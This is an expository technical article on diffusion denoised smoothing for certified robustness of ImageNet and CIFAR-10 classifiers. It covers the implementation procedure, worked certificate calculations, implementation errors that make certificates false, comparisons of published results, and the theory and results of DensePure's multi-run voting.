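Carlini and colleagues do not state which scale their σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 use, but their results show that it must be the 0-to-1 scale. At σ = 0.25 with 10,000 samples, they certify 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. If that σ were on the −1-to-1 scale, it would be 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, and radius 0.5 would require a lower bound on pA of Φ(4), or 0.99997. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies received the same label, the bound would be that high only if the certificate were allowed a 73%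 chance of being false.

### The full procedure

The method starts with a diffusion model and a classifier for the same kind of image. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT large, a transformer classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean images. The diffusion model was class-unconditional, meaning it took no label as input. This matters because the system has to predict the label.

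1. Choose σ on the 0-to-1 scale, compute ᾱ = 1/(1 + 4σ²), and look up the timestep t with the nearest ᾱₜ. This happens once.
2. Make a noisy copy y = x + σz, with a fresh random number for every color value.
3. Convert and scale it: xₜ = √ᾱ · (2y − 1).
4. Run the diffusion model once on xₜ and t, and turn its noise prediction ẑ into the clean estimate x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱ) · ẑ)/√ᾱ. Clip the result to the range −1 to 1.
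5. Resize x̂₀ to the classifier's input size, apply the classifier's own pixel normalization, and record the top label.
6. Run CERTIFY with steps 2 to 5 as its sampling loop, using 100 copies to guess the label and 10,000 fresh ones to bound pA. Keep σ on the 0-to-1 scale when computing the radius.

Steps 3 to 5 form the base classifier. Carlini and colleagues give pseudocode for the method and note that it fits in under 15 lines. Their voting routine is PREDICT, which returns a label without a radius, so code copied from the figure alone will classify inputs but not certify them.

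Step 4 needs only one call to the diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues found that their classifiers recognized images denoised in a single call more reliably than images from the standard multi-step process. In the code that accompanies many diffusion models, the function for one reverse step returns both the slightly less noisy image for the next step and a direct estimate of the clean image. Step 4 uses the clean estimate.

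Following one color value through the steps is a useful test of new code. With σ = 0.5, a color value of 0.80 and a random draw z = 0.8, the noisy value is 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20. This is 1.40 on the model's scale, and multiplying by 0.707 gives 0.990. The diffusion formula must give the same number from the clean value, which is 0.60 on the model's scale: 0.707 × 0.60 + 0.707 × 0.80 = 0.990. If the network then predicts ẑ = 0.7, the clean estimate is 1.40 − 0.70 = 0.70, or 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with the true 0.80.

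### One image certified by hand

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 97 of the first 100 copies get label A. Those 100 votes only determine the guess, which is A. Of the next 10,000 copies, 9,900 also get label A. This example sets the failure probability α to 0.001, the value used by Lee and by Salman and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues do not state the α behind their certificates.

The observed share of votes is 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound, about 0.9865, is the value of pA at which the probability of getting 9,900 or more votes out of 10,000 is exactly 0.001. Xiao and colleagues compute it in Python with a standard library function for two-sided intervals. They pass 2α to the function because the certificate needs only the lower bound. Passing α instead is a harmless error that reduces this radius by less than 0.01.

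Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.21, or about 1.11. Using the observed share of 0.99 would have given 1.16, so allowing for sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 5%. On the −1-to-1 scale, σ is 1.0 and the radius is 2.21, which equals 1.11 on the 0-to-1 scale.

If A is the correct label, the image counts towards certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 but not at 1.5.

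### Mistakes that only lower accuracy

Like a bad denoiser, any mistake inside steps 3 to 5 wastes accuracy but leaves the certificate true.

The most likely mistake is a wrong timestep. If the code omits the factor of two at σ = 0.25 on the linear schedule, it selects timestep 74 instead of 145. The diffusion model then removes too little noise, and the denoised images look grainy. A timestep that is too high removes real detail and makes the images too smooth. Denoising and classifying a few hundred noisy images at several timesteps around the computed one tests for this error, since accuracy should peak close to the computed timestep if it is correct. Xiao and colleagues' code has a timestep offset setting that makes this test easy. Counting from 0 instead of 1 shifts the timestep by one, which hardly matters because neighboring timesteps around 145 differ by less than 1% in noise level.

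A worse timestep error comes from confusing Carlini and colleagues' α with the α in most software, which is the single-step factor 1 − β. On the linear schedule, that factor never drops below 0.98, so a search for the value nearest to 0.8 returns the last timestep. The diffusion model then treats the input as almost pure noise, and accuracy collapses.

Clipping the noisy copy to the range 0 to 1, which happens automatically when a program saves it as an ordinary image file, also hurts accuracy. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the noisy values of a mid-gray pixel fall outside that range. After clipping, the noise is no longer Gaussian, and the diffusion model was not trained on such noise. If accuracy is poor even at a very small σ, the fault is more likely in step 5, usually a missing or doubled normalization.

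Halving the radius when σ is already on the 0-to-1 scale is a safe unit error because the certificates are still true, but their radii are half as large as they should be. The mistake shows up in the largest radius in the results, which is 0.80 instead of 1.60 with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples.

Even a correctly implemented pipeline is less accurate than the classifier is on clean images. Denoised images differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* aims to correct this shift with further training.

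### Mistakes that make the certificate false

Errors in the noise, the votes or the units of the radius are more dangerous, because accuracy can look normal or even better than it should.

Suppose the code converts the image to the −1-to-1 scale, adds noise with σ = 0.5 there, picks the matching timestep and reports σΦ⁻¹(bound) without halving it. The denoising is correct, but the noise is only 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, so the images are easier to classify and the reported radius is twice the proven one. With 9,900 votes, the code reports 1.11 instead of 0.55. The ceiling doesn't reveal this error, because the reported radii still run up to the usual 1.60. The error can be detected by subtracting the original image from a noisy copy, with both on the 0-to-1 scale, and computing the standard deviation of the difference. This should match σ to within about 1%, because an image of this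 size has so many color values. Unusually high accuracy for a given σ is a reason to run this test.

Reusing the selection samples is harder to spot. A programmer may draw a single batch of 10,000 copies, take its most common label, and compute the bound from the same votes. When two labels are nearly tied, the bound for either one can exceed one-half by chance, so the probability of a false certificate can approach 2α instead of α. The difference is negligible for an image with a clear majority. The mistake doesn't show up in accuracy figures, but it can be found by counting classifier calls, since the procedure above makes 10,100 per image and the faulty version makes only 10,000.

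Repeated noise does far more damage. If the program resets its random seed before every batch of 100, all 100 batches contain the same noisy copies, and the 10,000 votes contain only as much information as 100. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote would then produce a radius of 1.60, although 100 independent copies support only 0.75. This can happen by accident when someone fixes the seed of a random multi-step denoiser, which may share its random number generator with the smoothing noise. Xiao and colleagues' code can prevent this by saving the generator's state before denoising and restoring it afterward. When the noise does repeat, every vote count is a multiple of 100.

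Image resolution is the last possible source of error, because the radius applies to the image at the size it has when the program adds the noise. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report radii for 224 × 224 images to match earlier work. In Xiao and colleagues' version, the diffusion model works at 256 × 256 and the BEiT classifier takes 512 × 512. Enlarging the denoised image for the classifier is harmless because it happens inside the base classifier, but if the program enlarges the original before adding noise, the radius has to be converted back to the original size. Going from 224 to 256 pixels a side stretches the ℓ2 length of a smooth perturbation by 256/224, or about 14%, since the same change now covers more pixels. A radius of 0.50 at the larger size therefore covers only about 0.44 at the smaller one. A strict conversion has to divide by the largest stretch that the resizing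 can cause, which is somewhat greater.

It is simpler to add the noise at the diffusion model's own resolution and state the radius for that size. Adding the noise at 224 × 224 and then enlarging the noisy image gives a radius for the smaller image without any conversion, but enlarging blends neighboring pixels, so their noise is no longer independent and its standard deviation changes. The diffusion model has not learned to remove such noise, so accuracy drops.

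Carlini and colleagues do not state the image size at which they add the noise. If it is 256 × 256 and they did not convert the radii, the ImageNet radii they report are about 14% too large in comparison with methods that certify at 224 × 224. An exact comparison requires checking the image size at the line that adds the noise, both in their published code and in one's own.

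## What the 2022 certificates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 showed

Carlini and colleagues tested the procedure on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for both. On ImageNet they ran the 552-million-parameter diffusion model and BEiT large on 1,000 randomly chosen images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. On CIFAR-10 they combined a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT) that is 97.9% accurate on clean images, and certified all 10,000 test images with 100,000 noisy copies of each.

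### Certified accuracy at each noise level

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The last row gives, for each radius, the best earlier result from a network trained on noise. It combines the comparison tables from Carlini and colleagues and from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

| Noise level | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
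|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best trained on noise | – | 57.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

Smoothing lowers BEiT large's 88.6% accuracy on clean images by only six percentage points at σ = 0.25, but by 29 points at σ = 1.0.

On ImageNet, diffusion denoised smoothing leads in certified accuracy by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by nine at 1.0. DRT, which trains an ensemble of networks on noisy images, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, where the differences are within the sampling error on 1,000 images (about 1.5 points), and ten points ahead at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues claim in their introduction to beat every certified defense up to radius 2 on ImageNet, but their table supports that only up to 1.0. DRT's standard accuracy is lower, at 49.8%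 against 60.0% for diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 1.0.

Part of the deficit at radius 3.0 comes from the sample count. That radius requires a lower bound of 0.99865 on pA. With α = 0.001, at least 9,997 of 10,000 copies must agree to reach that bound, but 99,900 of 100,000 are enough, and most earlier methods used 100,000. CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75 requires the same pA. Carlini and colleagues certified 45.3% there with 100,000 copies, while a rerun in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with 10,000 certified 35.3%. At σ = 0.5 the same rerun is only about four points below the original, so the smaller count probably lowers the result by around five points at this extreme. A difference of that size would narrow the gap on ImageNet but not close it.

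Carlini and colleagues suspect that the rest of the deficit comes from the diffusion model. When an image is extremely noisy, the model may fill in content from another class, and the classifier then predicts that class.

On CIFAR-10, the lead disappears at a smaller radius. The last two rows come from the comparison table of Carlini and colleagues:

| | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
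| Diffusion model and ViT, σ = 0.25 | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 0 |
| Diffusion model and ViT, σ = 0.5 | 77.0 | 65.8 | 53.4 | 41.8 | 32.1 |
| Best trained on noise, CIFAR-10 data only | – | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| Best trained on noise, with extra data | – | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

At σ = 1.0 the ViT's standard accuracy falls to 49.5%, and that noise level does not give the best result at any of these radii. In the rerun in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified accuracy at this noise level was 32.2% at radius 0.5, 19.3% at 1.0 and 4.9% at 2.0.

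Carlini and colleagues claim a lead on CIFAR-10 up to radius 0.5. With unmodified models they lead only at 0.25, and at 0.5 an adversarially trained network that used extra data is ahead by 0.4 points. Fine-tuning the ViT on denoised images raises their result at 0.5 to 65.5%, which regains the lead. The lead probably ends at a smaller radius than on ImageNet because CIFAR-10 images are smaller. The same σ destroys more of a 32 × 32 image, since fewer pixels show each object and the denoiser has fewer neighboring pixels to compare.

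### The 14-point and 30-point gains

In their abstract, Carlini and colleagues report two gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Their 71.1% is 14 points above the best earlier result for any certified defense, the 57% reached by both MACER, which trains a network to enlarge its certified radius directly, and Boosting, which averages an ensemble. They also report a gain of 30 points "over denoised smoothing", using Lee's 41% as the baseline. The gain over the original denoised smoothing of Salman and colleagues, which certified 33%, is 38 points.

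Both subtractions are correct, but the systems they compare differ in more than the denoiser. Most of the earlier noise-trained results come from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. BEiT large has 305 million parameters and was trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues mark this extra data in their tables but ran no ImageNet experiment without it.

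The nearest substitute is a rerun with a weaker classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) put a vision transformer with 81.35% clean accuracy behind the diffusion model and certified 500 images. Certified accuracy was 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0. The classifier was seven points less accurate on clean images than the original, and certified accuracy fell by ten points at radius 0.5 and 13 at 1.0. This shrinks the lead over noise training at radius 0.5 from 14 points to four, and at 1.0 the method falls about four points behind.

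Denoised smoothing turns any improvement in ordinary image classification into better certificates, while a noise-trained network needs a new training run each time. This is an advantage for anyone who already has a strong classifier, but the 2022 results do not show that denoising beats noise training when both start from equally good models. Testing that would require training a network of BEiT's size on noise with BEiT's data, which none of the methods in the 2022 comparison did.

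### Separating the denoiser from the classifier on CIFAR-10

Carlini and colleagues ran such a control on CIFAR-10. They replaced the ViT, which had been trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, with a 36-million-parameter Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model was also trained only on CIFAR-10, so the system used no outside data.

A later experiment lets us split the gain further. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* includes a test of the frozen pipeline with a ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues defended with their custom denoisers. The table lists certified accuracy in percent at the best σ for each radius.

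| Denoiser | Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | ResNet-110 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion model | ViT | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Of the 22-point improvement at radius 0.5, changing the denoiser while keeping the ResNet-110 accounts for about four points, the better convolutional network for ten or eleven, and the ViT for seven. The split is rough, but most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from better classifiers. The *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* run covers 500 images, which leaves a sampling error of about two points, and its ResNet-110 is a different trained copy. The custom denoisers also had an advantage, because Salman and colleagues trained them against the classifier they were meant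 to protect.

Without outside data, the frozen pipeline is no better than noise training. The Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy of 70.6% at radius 0.25 is just below MACER's 71.0%, and it trails the best noise-trained results by 5 points at 0.5, 12 at 0.75 and 14 at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues call it competitive up to 0.5, which is generous given the 5-point gap at that radius. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raises its certified accuracy at 0.5 to 63.8%, higher than any earlier method restricted to CIFAR-10 data.

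The ViT's lead over the Wide-ResNet in standard accuracy grows with the noise level. It is 2.7 points on clean images and, after smoothing, 4.3 points at σ = 0.25, 11.2 at σ = 0.5 and 16.3 at σ = 1.0. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the ViT is more robust to the distribution shift caused by denoising, and the growing gap fits that explanation. Accuracy on denoised images at the intended σ is therefore a better guide for choosing a classifier than accuracy on clean images. It remains unclear whether the ViT's advantage comes from the extra data or the transformer architecture, since both changed together.

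### Why training on many noise levels helps

A diffusion model is trained on every noise level, while a custom denoiser is trained on only one. To measure the effect of this difference, Carlini and colleagues trained seven new diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a different set of noise levels. They then denoised images in one step and measured how often the unmodified ViT classified them correctly. The entries give this percentage for single denoised copies, so they are not certified accuracies.

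| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full range of a diffusion model | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A model trained only at σ = 0.5 is useless at the other two noise levels. Surprisingly, it is also worse at σ = 0.5, where it scores 60.1%, against 68.1% for the model trained on three levels and 72.3% for the model trained on the full range.

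Most of the benefit of training on other noise levels comes from levels below the one used in the test. At σ = 0.25, adding the lower levels raises accuracy from 79.0% to 84.5%, and adding all the higher ones brings only one more point. At σ = 1.0, the lower levels add more than ten points, while levels above 1.0 slightly reduce accuracy. A plausible explanation is that lightly noised images keep fine detail, so the network can learn from them what natural textures and edges look like and use that knowledge when heavier noise hides these features. Carlini and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

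Small differences in this table mean little. In another test in the paper, one-shot denoising at σ = 1.0 gave the ViT 50.8%, six points above the last row, and a deterministic multi-step sampler did better. The main finding agrees with Lee's earlier result for score networks.

The experiment explains only part of the advantage over the denoisers of Salman and colleagues, because all seven models were diffusion models, whereas the custom denoisers were networks such as DnCNN. It also suggests that when a denoiser must be trained for unusual data, it is better to train it on every noise level from zero up to the largest σ needed. One network can then be used for all the certificates, and it should denoise better than a separate network for each σ.

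### The ImageNet record since 2022

Jang and colleagues appear to have the best ImageNet results on the protocol of Carlini and colleagues, which uses 1,000 images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. They kept the same diffusion model but fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, changing only about 1% of its parameters. The classifier is a ViT with 87 million parameters, less than a third the size of BEiT large. It also relies on extra data, as it was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs from the web.

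The table compares the main contenders. Each entry is the best over the noise levels tried, in percent.

| Method | Images | Copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – | 13.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 30.7 | – |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |
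| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 100 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

At radius 0.5 the fine-tuned system is 0.8 points above the frozen pipeline of 2022, a difference well within sampling error. At larger radii it scores six to ten points higher than the frozen pipeline and overtakes the noise-trained networks, though at 2.5 it is less than two points above DRT's 29.0%. Jang and colleagues give no figure for radius 3.0, so among results on 500 images or more, DRT's 23.4% still seems to be the highest at that radius.

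The 2025 figures in the last row are higher at every radius, and they too come from a classifier trained further on denoised images, with the noise chosen to mislead it. But they were measured on only 100 test images, which gives a 95% margin of about ten points in either direction when accuracy is near 50%. The 74% at radius 0.5 is therefore no evidence of an improvement on 71.9%. The curve is also uneven, losing two points between radii 2.0 and 2.5 and nine between 2.5 and 3.0, which can easily happen when each image counts for a full point. The comparison within that experiment is more reliable evidence. When the same classifier was left frozen, its certified accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower at every radius.

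Lei and colleagues have the strongest recent result without a separate denoiser. Their method, rRCM, first trains a transformer to give similar internal representations to an image at neighboring noise levels and different ones to different images. It then fine-tunes the network with labels, once per σ, so that the network can label a noisy image directly. They say that rRCM beats diffusion-based methods at every radius on ImageNet, but their comparison uses the rerun with the 81%-accurate classifier. Against Carlini and colleagues' published figures, rRCM is seven points behind at radius 0.5, three behind at 1.0, and two or three ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Since its pretraining used ImageNet, it is arguably the better guide to what noise training can do without web-scale data.

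### Which published figures are comparable

The largest distortions in published comparisons come from the classifier, because papers often compare methods that use different ones. For example, *DiffSmooth* (2023), which combines a diffusion model with a vote over slightly perturbed reconstructions, reports 39.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on noise. When Lei and colleagues reran it with a vision transformer fine-tuned on ordinary Gaussian noise, it reached at most 28.2%. Both figures are valid, but a table that lists either one beside another method's result compares classifiers as much as methods.

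Papers test on different subsets of images because certification is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points for 1,000 images, four for 500 and six for 250. These margins apply to figures from separate papers. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy.

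Some reruns fall short of the published results by more than the choice of test images explains. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* repeated the ImageNet pipeline with the same kind of diffusion model and BEiT classifier. Its certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5 was 64.4%, against the original 67.8%, and at σ = 1.0 and radius 1.5 it was 29.4%, against 35.5%. The rerun's figures are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images. Chance could produce the smaller difference, but the larger one is more than twice its standard error, so some setting probably differed too. A new method that beats its own rerun of the pipeline by three points may therefore not beat the published result.

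The number of copies matters little except near the ceiling. Lei and colleagues certified a smaller version of rRCM with 10,000 and with 100,000 copies, and the larger number added at most one point at any radius up to 2.5. The noise level matters more. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the diffusion model and BEiT classifier of the 2022 experiments, but tests σ = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on 250 images, each from a different class. Its results are not comparable with those at σ = 0.25 or 0.5.

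Image size could account for part of the 2022 lead on ImageNet. If the radii are 14% too large because the noise was added at 256 × 256 pixels, a fair comparison at radius 0.5 would use the diffusion results at about 0.57. Interpolating between the σ = 0.5 entries gives a certified accuracy of roughly 66% there, so the lead over 57% would shrink to about nine points. Comparisons among methods that reuse the 2022 pipeline would hardly change.

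Some papers report deterministic certificates, which come from networks whose output provably changes only slowly with the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters. These certificates involve no sampling and always hold, unlike those from CERTIFY. Where no false certificate is acceptable, a deterministic result can therefore be more useful than a smoothing result, even if its certified accuracy is lower at the same radius.

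## One denoising step, many steps, or a vote over several reconstructions

All the 2022 certificates used one-shot denoising. A defender can also use multi-step denoising to get a finished image, or repeat that several times and take a vote over the classifier's predictions. Each choice makes a different base classifier, with its own pA and certified radius for the same image.

### What the model can return for one noisy image

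One-shot denoising returns the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy image. A random multi-step run returns one of those clean images, and more likely images come up more often. Voting repeats the random run, classifies each result, and returns the most common label.

*Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of only two "images", the numbers +1 and −1, which are equally common. Noise of standard deviation t turns one of them into a noisy value y, and the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probability, is tanh(y/t²). If t = 1 and y = 0.2, the original was +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%, so the average is about 0.2, which isn't in the dataset. A classifier that has seen only +1 and −1 may respond unpredictably to 0.2, which is the equivalent of a blurry photograph.

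Suppose the original was +1. A single random run returns +1 with probability 60%. A vote of five runs is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 40 about 87%, counting ties as failures. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each run had only a 40% chance of giving the right label and otherwise always gave the same wrong one, a vote of 40 would be right about 7% of the time. When the wrong labels are scattered over many classes, as they can be on ImageNet, a 40% chance per run is still enough for the right label to win nearly every vote.

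A diffusion model also defines a deterministic path from each noisy image to a clean one, which is the solution of the probability flow ODE. Solving it takes several small steps but adds no new noise. In the example, every positive y ends at +1 and every negative y ends at −1.

These outputs lead to different certificates. With σ = 1 and an original of +1, the noisy value is positive 84% of the time, so the deterministic path has pA = 0.84 and a radius of 1.0, the distance from +1 to the midpoint between the two images. Averaged over all noisy values, one random run returns +1 in 77.5% of cases, which gives a radius of 0.76. A vote over very many runs nearly always returns the more likely value, so its radius is almost 1.0.

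Voting doesn't always raise pA, because the share of reconstructions classified correctly varies from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose there are two labels, and this share is 90% for half of the copies and 30% for the other half. A single run is correct 60% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.25σ. A majority vote over 40 reconstructions is almost always correct on the first half and almost never on the second, so pA falls to about 0.5 and CERTIFY abstains. If the share were 60% for every copy, the vote would raise pA to 0.87 and the radius to 1.13σ.

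### Invented detail

Carlini and colleagues argue for a single denoising step because the noisy image already contains all the available information about the original. Each further random step adds new noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The diffusion model then replaces what was lost with details it generates, and these partly determine the classification.

Their evidence is a set of example pictures. They added noise at σ = 1.0 to ImageNet photographs, denoised each one both in a single step and with the full random process, and showed the label that BEiT gave each result. The one-shot images were blurry but mostly faithful to the originals. The full process produced sharp, realistic images, but they often showed something else.

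In the later ImageNet rerun with an 81%-accurate vision transformer, Lei and colleagues found that replacing one-shot denoising with a single random reconstruction made in five steps lowered certified accuracy from 61.0% to 57.0% at radius 0.5, and from 28.0% to 22.2% at radius 1.5. Only standard accuracy stayed about the same.

The argument about lost information applies only to random steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried the deterministic EDM sampler, which on CIFAR-10 takes 18 steps and 35 calls to the diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of single denoised copies that each of two unmodified classifiers recognized.

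| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One-shot | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | Deterministic, 35 calls | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One-shot | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | Deterministic, 35 calls | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

At σ = 1.0 the Wide-ResNet gains 18 points and the ViT only three, which leaves them nearly level. The ViT's large advantage at high noise therefore seems to come mostly from tolerating the blurry images that one-step denoising produces, and a classifier without that tolerance has more to gain from multi-step denoising. Carlini and colleagues do not name the network used for the deterministic rows, and a better network could account for part of the gain. They also did not certify anything with this sampler.

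### The theory behind DensePure

Xiao and colleagues kept the random process and added a vote. Their method, DensePure, starts from a theorem about the distribution of the reconstructions. If the reverse process is exact and starts from a noisy image y at the matching timestep, the probability density of ending at a clean image x is proportional to

p(x) · exp( −‖x − y‖₂² / 2σ² ),

where p is the density of natural images. The proof is Bayes' rule, because the exact reverse process has the same joint distribution as the forward one. The first factor favors common images, and the second favors images close to y. In the two-number example the weights are e^−0.32 for +1 and e^−0.72 for −1, which gives 60% and 40% again. Images with p(x) = 0 never appear, so every reconstruction is a plausible clean image.

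If the classifier labels clean images correctly, the share of reconstructions with a given label is then the probability of that label given y. The most common label is the best guess from y on average over all images, but for an individual image it can be worse than a single run, as in the 90% and 30% case above.

Xiao and colleagues' second theorem concerns a simpler purifier, which always returns the single most probable reconstruction. That reconstruction is x₀ rather than some differently labeled image x₀′ when

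(y − x₀)·(x₀′ − x₀) < σ² log( p(x₀)/p(x₀′) ) + ‖x₀′ − x₀‖₂²/2.

If x₀ and x₀′ are equally common, the boundary between them lies at the midpoint. If x₀ is more common, the boundary moves towards x₀′. Each rival image cuts off a half-space in this way, leaving a convex region around x₀. Every other image with the same label has its own region, and the purifier gives the right label anywhere in the union of these regions. An attack that pushes a picture of a cat into the region of another cat therefore fails. The union can be much larger than a ball around one image.

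The formula may also explain why high noise causes invented content. Take two images at distance 2, one ten times as common as the other. At σ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.29 from the common image and 0.71 from the rare one. At σ = 1.0, it is 2.15 from the common image, beyond the rare one, so the purifier replaces the rare image with the common one even without an attack.

Nobody can compute these regions for photographs. The formula requires p, and Xiao and colleagues note that finding the largest ball inside a union of convex sets is typically NP-hard (no efficient method is known). The vote also differs from the purifier in the theorem because it estimates the label with the largest total probability, which can differ from the label of the single most probable image. For example, one cat picture can be more probable than any single dog picture, even when the dog pictures are more probable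 in total.

The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The density p must be twice continuously differentiable and have a finite second moment. Digital photographs take only finitely many values, so this is an idealization.
- The process and the learned score function must satisfy regularity conditions that limit how fast they grow and change.
- The reverse process must be exact, whereas DensePure uses a trained network and ten steps.

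A third theorem covers imperfect networks by equating the gap between the exact and learned distributions with a form of the training loss. Its proof averages the network's error over all noisy images, but the reconstructions of one attacked image follow their own distribution, so a low training loss does not guarantee a small gap for that image.

### A certificate for a base classifier with its own randomness

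DensePure's certificate needs none of these assumptions. The algorithm turns each noisy copy into one vote for CERTIFY:

1. Make the noisy copy, match the timestep and rescale, as in one-shot denoising.
2. From this same copy, run the random reverse process K = 40 times, each run with its own random numbers and b = 10 steps spread evenly over the schedule. At σ = 0.25, which is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, the linear schedule starts at timestep 145, so each run visits roughly every 15th timestep.
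3. Classify the 40 reconstructions and return the most common label.

This takes 400 calls to the diffusion model per noisy copy, compared with one for one-shot denoising. The output depends on both the smoothing noise and the random numbers drawn in step 2, so the certificate has to cover a base classifier that can give different labels for identical inputs.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers random base classifiers, because the random case reduces to the deterministic one. All the random numbers that the base classifier draws can be generated from one long list w of independent standard normal numbers, so the classifier is a fixed function of x + σz and w. We can treat σw as extra pixels attached to the image. The enlarged image is then (x, 0) + σ(z, w), where the extra pixels are zero before the noise and receive Gaussian noise of the same variance as the real ones. The theorem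 holds in any dimension, so it applies to this enlarged image.

The attacker can change x by δ but cannot change the extra pixels, so the perturbation of the enlarged image is (δ, 0), whose length is ‖δ‖₂. The label stays constant whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is now the probability of label A over both the smoothing noise and the base classifier's own randomness. CERTIFY estimates this probability when it draws both afresh for each copy.

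Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result that gives another proof of the certified radius. If h(y) is any function with values between 0 and 1, averaging it over Gaussian noise around x and applying Φ⁻¹ gives a number that changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when x moves by δ. Taking h(y) as the probability that the base classifier returns A for the noisy copy y leads to the same radius. With one random run, h(y) is the share of reconstructions labelled A, such as 0.6. Any gain from a majority vote comes from moving h(y) towards 0 or 1. Averaging the 40 labels as fractional votes would give the same pA as a single run.

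The 40 labels for one noisy copy share the same smoothing noise, so they are not independent. Passing all 400,000 labels from 10,000 copies to the Clopper–Pearson formula would give a bound that is too high and certificates that may be false, so only the 10,000 majority labels can be used in the formula. K and b are also part of the base classifier, so a certificate computed with 40 votes does not cover a deployed system that uses one vote.

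### What 40 votes gain

Xiao and colleagues tested DensePure with the diffusion model and BEiT classifier from the 2022 experiments. They used 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, and reran one-shot denoising for comparison. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
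| One-shot, their rerun | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| One-shot, as published | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

DensePure gains four to 11 points over the rerun, and seven on average. The gain tends to grow with the radius. At σ = 1.0, it is 3.6 points at radius 0.5 and 11.2 at radius 2.0.

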